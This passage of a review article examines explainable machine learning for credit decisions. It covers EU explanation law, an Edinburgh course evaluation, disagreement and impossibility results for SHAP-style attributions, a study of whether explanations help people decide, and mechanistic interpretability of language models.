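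A bank would still have to run the comparison on its own records. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, did best at predicting quantities. For classification, which includes loan approval, the methods had no stable ranking, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would do best. So trying only one or two transparent models, as a hurried reader of the survey might, is not a fair test.

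*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) improves on the survey's first two steps. It recommends starting with linear models and decision trees, then moving gradually to more complex models through generalised additive models, and carefully measuring the gain in performance. Hybrid models are another compromise, which Belle and Papantonis mention only as a direction for future research. For example, penalised logistic tree regression, a credit-scoring method, extracts non-linear effects from decision trees and adds them as terms to a logistic regression.

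### European law on explaining credit decisions

The choice of model also affects what a lender can tell a rejected applicant. Belle and Papantonis note that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires meaningful information about the reasoning behind automated decisions. Rudin had complained that the law left it unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

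The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified part of this in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result may meet this requirement, but just handing over a complex formula does not. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

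Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the main elements of certain decisions and the role an AI system played in them. It covers high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems.

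Neither the ruling nor Article 86 requires a transparent model. Of Jane's methods, the counterfactual comes closest to what the Court suggested might be enough. A list of SHAP scores would probably need putting into plainer terms. The words "actually applied" also give legal weight to Rudin's point about fidelity, since a surrogate may reach the right answer from features the model never used. The ruling does not bind British courts, so it would not directly govern a bank that lends only in the United Kingdom.

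### Readers and the Edinburgh course

The survey has found readers, but it is unclear whether they are the data scientists it was written for. Altmetric, which tracks attention to research, lists 597 people who saved the article in Mendeley, a reference manager. It gives a professional status for 357 of them, of whom 262 are students or researchers. Data scientists in industry have less reason to use a reference manager, so these figures are weak evidence of how many of them have read the survey.

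The clearest example of the survey in use is a course that Belle, Papantonis and two colleagues built at the University of Edinburgh. They created it partly because Kaur and colleagues had found data scientists misusing explanation tools. They based the course on the survey, a review by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, and a textbook by Molnar. The choice of methods came from the survey, as did the idea of a data scientist who answers stakeholders' questions. Bueff and colleagues first described the course in 2022, then published a longer account in a journal as *Explainability in machine learning* (2025).

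The journal article describes nine lectures. Two introduce machine learning and explainability, six cover the methods in Jane's story, and the last discusses future research. Students work through four programming notebooks on SHAP, counterfactuals, anchors and inTrees. For the final project they choose a dataset and a model, apply at least two explanation methods, and try to persuade an imaginary stakeholder to accept or reject the model. One suggested task is to convince a bank to reject a credit-scoring model.

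Sixteen students, fourteen of them previously unfamiliar with the subject, answered a questionnaire at the end of the course. The 2025 paper adds no answers to the sixteen reported in 2022. The main result is a course quality score of 12,050, which sums the students' answers to twelve statements, each counted from −100 for strong disagreement to +100 for strong agreement. If everyone answered every statement, the maximum was 19,200 and the average answer was about 63, slightly above "agree".

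On a scale from 1 to 5, students rated how much the course had improved their understanding at 4.56 on average, and how well they had grasped the differences between methods at 4.19. Their confidence in applying the methods to their own models averaged only 3.5, and half of them rated it 4 or 5.

That is hard to reconcile with the abstract of the 2025 article, which says that 89% of students demonstrated confidence in analysing a model from several perspectives. The 89% cannot be a share of 16 students, since 14 would be 87.5% and 15 would be about 94%. It comes from the final projects, where about 89% of students used at least three explanation methods although only two were compulsory. Bueff and colleagues took this as a sign of confidence, but did not ask the students. They also report that about 26% of students tried both a transparent and an opaque model, and that 15% barely passed.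 They do not give the number of projects, but the smallest class that fits all three percentages has 27 students.

The 26% figure suggests that the survey's first step is easy to skip. The instructions did not ask for a transparent model, and the course focused on explaining opaque ones, so most students went straight to an opaque model. The students who barely passed had applied the methods adequately but used the results too little in their arguments.

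Most students found interpreting and evaluating the explanations the hardest part. Bueff and colleagues had already seen this in the first assignment, on SHAP. All 19 students whose work they examined passed, answering at least six of the eight questions correctly. The students could run the code but did worse at comparing the importance of features and interpreting SHAP's graphs. Yet 13 of the 16 questionnaire respondents rated themselves successful or very successful at evaluating explanations, which makes self-assessment a doubtful measure of this skill. For later versions of the course, the 2025 article recommends templates for reading the output, comparisons of two methods on the same data, and exercises with deliberately flawed explanations.

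Only sixteen people responded, so one person's answer changes a percentage by more than six points. The evaluation had no comparison group and did not test the same skills before and after the course, so it cannot show how much students learned or whether another course would have taught them more. In 2022 Bueff and colleagues were collecting answers from an industry partner and hoped to add them. The 2025 article says that data scientists in banking had taken the course, but its analysis still includes only the university students.

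## What later research found about explanation methods and neural networks

Belle and Papantonis advise data scientists to combine several explanation methods, but later research found that these methods often conflict.

### How often explanation methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, as Belle and Papantonis's survey recommends. Twenty-one had often seen the methods disagree. They saw a disagreement when two methods picked different top features, ordered them differently or gave them opposite signs. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Different scores alone did not bother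 them, since nearly all thought that LIME's coefficients and SHAP's values were not comparable.

Krishna and colleagues based six measures on these complaints. *Feature agreement* is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, and *rank agreement* is the share that also have the same rank in both. Suppose LIME ranks an applicant's salary first, missed payments second and age third, while SHAP ranks missed payments first, salary second and loan term third. Feature agreement is two thirds, but rank agreement is zero.

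They then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants, meaning that one method's ranking tended to reverse the other's. Disagreement was stronger on a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, possibly because it has twenty features instead of seven. For news articles, rank agreement was mostly below 0.1. For images, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a rank correlation of 0.001.

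Feature agreement was higher on the COMPAS data, partly because the comparison used the top five of only seven features. Two random sets of five would share about 71% of their features on average.

Explanation methods sometimes disagree because they measure different things. For example, a loan score might add 1 point for each £10,000 of salary and subtract 3 for each missed payment. The gradient measures how fast the score changes with each feature, so it always ranks missed payments first. Another method, Gradient × Input, multiplies that rate by the feature's value. For an applicant who earns £50,000 and missed one payment, it gives salary 5 points and missed payments −3, so salary comes first. Both results are correct, and the model is completely transparent. The data scientist only has to know what each method measures.

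Many users do not seem to choose on that basis. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and industry practitioners pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. The second reason is especially worrying, because a data scientist who trusts only the explanations they expect will miss unexpected behavior in a model. Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of responses either gave an arbitrary rule of thumb for resolving disagreements or said the person did not know how, but this was 12 of only 14 people. The other two suggested measuring something like fidelity.

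*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanation methods to the model's training objective, so that developers can control how much disagreement they accept. However, two explanations that agree can still both be misleading.

### What feature scores cannot reveal

A refused applicant may want to know whether a higher salary would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that SHAP scores cannot reliably answer this for flexible models. The result covers every method that has two properties, *completeness* and *linearity*, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks. Completeness, called local accuracy in SHAP, means that the scores sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of each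 feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

Suppose two models use only salary to calculate an applicant's approval score. Both give one applicant 0.6 and average 0.5 over all applicants. Completeness then requires salary's attribution to be the difference, 0.1, in both models. Yet the first model's output may rise with salary at this point while the second's falls. The general proof uses the same idea. Whatever a model does near the applicant, one can change its behaviour far away until the average, and therefore the attribution, takes any chosen value.

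Bilodeau and colleagues express this as a test that must tell two kinds of model apart, such as rising and falling ones. Its *sensitivity* and *specificity* are the rates at which it correctly identifies each kind, in the worst case. For any test that uses only the feature scores,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss already reaches 1, with 0.5 for each.

The theorem has two main conditions. The first is that the feature can vary around the applicant's value and the comparison data include cases outside that neighbourhood. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet the second condition, but linear models do not, and for them the scores do reveal the direction. A random forest's output moves in steps, so the theorem as stated does not cover Jane's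 model. Her forest can still behave quite differently near an applicant and far away, so the same caution seems sensible.

A worst-case theorem could matter little in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, including one on credit approval. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the explanation methods' scores predicted the effect on the network's output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost all experiments. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

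Their alternative is to change the feature and run the model again. Suppose a 5% change in one feature might move the output by at least 1%, and the output never changes faster than the feature. By their formula, five random queries would detect such an effect about 92% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows quickly with the number of features that vary together, reaching about 20,000 for ten features.

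This supports the survey's advice to combine methods and gives a stronger reason for it. For example, Jane's SHAP scores may not reliably show how a different salary would change the model's prediction. Her ICE plot shows this directly because it is made by querying the model at different salaries.

Correlated features make even simple models hard to explain. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for individual features can fail with just one group of correlated features, and proves a positive result for scores given to whole groups. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds a problem with retraining. Suppose salary and savings are strongly correlated, and retraining produces two equally accurate models, one relying more on salary and the other more on savings. A ranking that stays the same for both models must be wrong about one of them, so no ranking of the two features can be both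 stable and faithful to each model. The only way to avoid this is to leave the two features unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete. The core proof is four lines long and has been verified in Lean, a proof-checking language.

How much this matters depends on the model. For boosted trees, *The Attribution Impossibility* derives a ratio of 1 / (1 − ρ²) between the scores of two features with correlation ρ. By this formula, one feature would score about five times as high as the other at a correlation of 0.9, but experiments led to a correction of the formula. The paper argues less formally that the imbalance in a random forest shrinks as the number of trees grows. Jane's choice of a random forest may therefore have made her rankings more stable than boosted trees would have.

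### When the deciding feature scores zero

Another line of criticism compares Shapley values with logic. A set of features is *sufficient* if fixing their values guarantees the model's output, whatever the other features are. A feature is *relevant* to a decision if it belongs to at least one sufficient set from which nothing can be removed. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a model with two yes-or-no features, A and B:

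| A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the first row, A is 1, which makes the output 1 whatever the value of B, so A is relevant and B is not. But the Shapley value of A is 0 and that of B is 0.25. The average output over all four rows is 0.75, so learning A first raises the expected output by 0.25, to 1. Learning A after B lowers it by 0.25, from 1.25 to 1, and the two changes cancel out. Learning B first raises the expected output by 0.5, and learning it after A changes nothing, for an average of 0.25.

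Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked how common such cases are. They went through all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features, with every combination of inputs equally likely. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for at least one of the 16 possible inputs. The problem affected at most about 10% of individual inputs, and an irrelevant feature had the highest score in under 0.2%. Most of these functions are also very unlike a model trained on real data, so the figures do not predict how often SHAP would mislead a bank. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that functions with this problem exist for any number of features.

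Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations. A defender could reply that they measure something else. B does affect the model's output when A is 0, and learning that B is 1 raises the expected output. The Shapley rule guarantees a score of zero only for features that never affect the output. This would justify the mathematics, but not the usual practice of reading the highest bar in a SHAP chart as the reason for the decision. In this example, someone who did that would pick the feature that made no difference.

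The critics have also proposed a fix. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces the fault to SHAP's rule for valuing a set of features. *The Explanation Game* (2025) keeps the Shapley formula but replaces this rule with one based on sufficiency. If a set is worth 1 when it guarantees the output and 0 otherwise, A scores 1 and B scores 0, as the logic requires. For models that predict a quantity, the user must also choose how large a change in output counts as a difference. The new scores are at least as hard to compute exactly as the old ones, and they do not measure how far a feature moved the output, which some SHAP users want to know.

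### Do explanations help people decide?

In *Why not both?*, Papantonis and Belle (2023) tested whether an imperfect explanation could still be useful. They recruited 112 people online in the United States. Participants saw eight facts about a person, such as age, education and occupation, and predicted whether that person earned more than $100,000. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. After 12 practice rounds with feedback, each participant made 16 predictions without feedback. Papantonis and Belle chose the cases so that the model was right 75% of the time.

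Papantonis and Belle assigned participants at random to four groups, each of which saw everything the previous group saw and something more:

| Help shown | Accuracy before help | Accuracy after help |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | 70.5% | 77.9% |
| Also its confidence in that prediction | 74.1% | 78.5% |
| Also its general reliability for each answer | 77.6% | 79.9% |
| Also local and global SHAP explanations | 76.7% | 78.3% |

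All four groups finished within two percentage points of each other, so the explanations did not lead to better decisions. The last two groups did not improve significantly, perhaps because they started from a higher level. When both the participants and the model were confident, the explanation group's accuracy fell by about five points after they saw the help. Papantonis and Belle suggest that participants may have relied too much on the model or had too much information to take in.

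The explanations did improve understanding of the model. In a final test, 64% of the explanation group correctly named the feature that mattered most for a particular person, while nobody in the other groups did. This was a single question, and random guessing should have produced a few correct answers in the other groups, so the intuitive answer was probably wrong. The explanation group was also better at predicting the model's output and at judging which changes would reverse it, although the explanations did not give these answers directly. The group was no better at spotting the model's mistakes.

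Participants were poor judges of their own understanding. Those who saw only the model's predictions did much worse on the test than those who saw explanations, but did not rate their understanding significantly lower. This is another reason to doubt the self-ratings from the Edinburgh course.

An independent 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues had a similar result on accuracy. According to Papantonis and Belle, it found that showing people a model's confidence improved the decisions they made with it, and that adding explanations brought no further gain. Explanations may still be useful to a bank despite both results, because Papantonis and Belle tested only one type of explanation, on members of the public with little at stake. But a loan officer who mainly needs to know when to trust the model may get as much from a confidence figure, while a risk analyst who has to understand the model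 has more use for SHAP.

### What the survey says about deep networks

Belle and Papantonis give deep neural networks only a short section. They describe two main approaches, simplification and feature relevance.

Most simplification methods extract rules. *Pedagogical* methods treat the network as a closed box and learn rules from its inputs and outputs. *Decompositional* methods analyze individual neurons. DeepRED, for example, uses decision trees to describe each hidden layer in terms of the one before, then merges the results into rules for the whole network. *Eclectic* methods combine the two approaches, for instance by grouping hidden neurons and linking the groups to the inputs. *Distillation*, another kind of simplification, trains a simpler "student" model to imitate the network. Belle and Papantonis note that simplification becomes harder as networks gain layers, which made feature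 relevance methods more popular.

Two of these compare the case with a reference. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity with its activity for a reference input, and uses the differences to score the features. Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from a neutral *baseline* to the actual case and adds up the gradients on the way. The score of feature j is

(xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (b + α(x − b)) dα

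where f is the network, x is the case and b is the baseline. Suppose a model multiplies two features, with values 2 and 3. From a baseline of zero for both, each feature scores 3, and the scores sum to the output, 6. From a baseline of one for both, the first scores 2 and the second 3, which sum to 5, the difference between 6 and the baseline's output of 1. The choice of baseline has turned a tie into a ranking. Bilodeau and colleagues found that it also affected accuracy in their experiments, with no way to know the right baseline in advance.

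Belle and Papantonis present completeness as one reason to trust Integrated Gradients. The later impossibility theorems make this hard to maintain for questions about what would happen if a feature changed. The paper also does not discuss language models, whose inputs are long texts and whose answers may depend on facts that aren't in the input. A score for each word can't show how such a model used a fact it learned in training.

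### Looking inside a language model

*Mechanistic interpretability* tries to find the internal computations that produce a network's output. In March 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published a detailed study of this kind, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which examined their model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to reproduce the computations of the model's layers using only a few of its own units at a time. Many of these units, called *internal features*, respond to one recognisable idea, such as Texas. The researchers could then trace which features influenced others on the way to an answer.

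In one example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The trace suggested that "Dallas" activated internal features for Texas, which then combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". To test this, the researchers replaced the Texas features in the original model with those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than a plausible diagram, because the proposed mechanism correctly predicted the effect of the intervention.

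The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It does not explain why the model attends to some earlier words and not others, and the second network can produce the same output as the original through different computations. Rudin's objection to surrogates therefore also applies to explanations of a network's internal workings, which makes tests on the original model important.

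In the same month, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from a more practical test of *sparse autoencoders*, a related technique that breaks a layer's activity into a few internal features at a time. The team tried to use these features to detect harmful intent in users' requests. A *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity, did better, especially on requests unlike those in its training data. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The result concerns one use of the technique, but it suggests that readable internal features can leave out important information.

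The methods in the survey and mechanistic interpretability differ in what they can offer:

| | Methods such as SHAP and counterfactuals | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which inputs affected this decision, and what would change it? | Which internal computation produced this output? |
| Evidence | outputs for altered inputs | effects of altering internal features |
| Access needed | often only inputs and outputs | the network's weights and internal activity |
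| Main users | data scientists, risk analysts and, in plain language, customers | researchers and model developers |

Belle and Papantonis anticipated part of this work. They called for stronger model-specific methods, which could improve fidelity and analyse a model's inner workings instead of only explaining its outcome. They also expected these methods to be more efficient, but that has not happened for language models so far, because researchers must train a large second network before they can trace anything.

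A bank that used a language model to assess loans might want this kind of analysis to check whether the model infers an applicant's ethnicity from their name. An applicant who was refused would need to know which facts counted against them and what would have led to approval. They would learn little of this from a diagram of the model's internal features, but the bank can often find it out by changing the application and rerunning the model.
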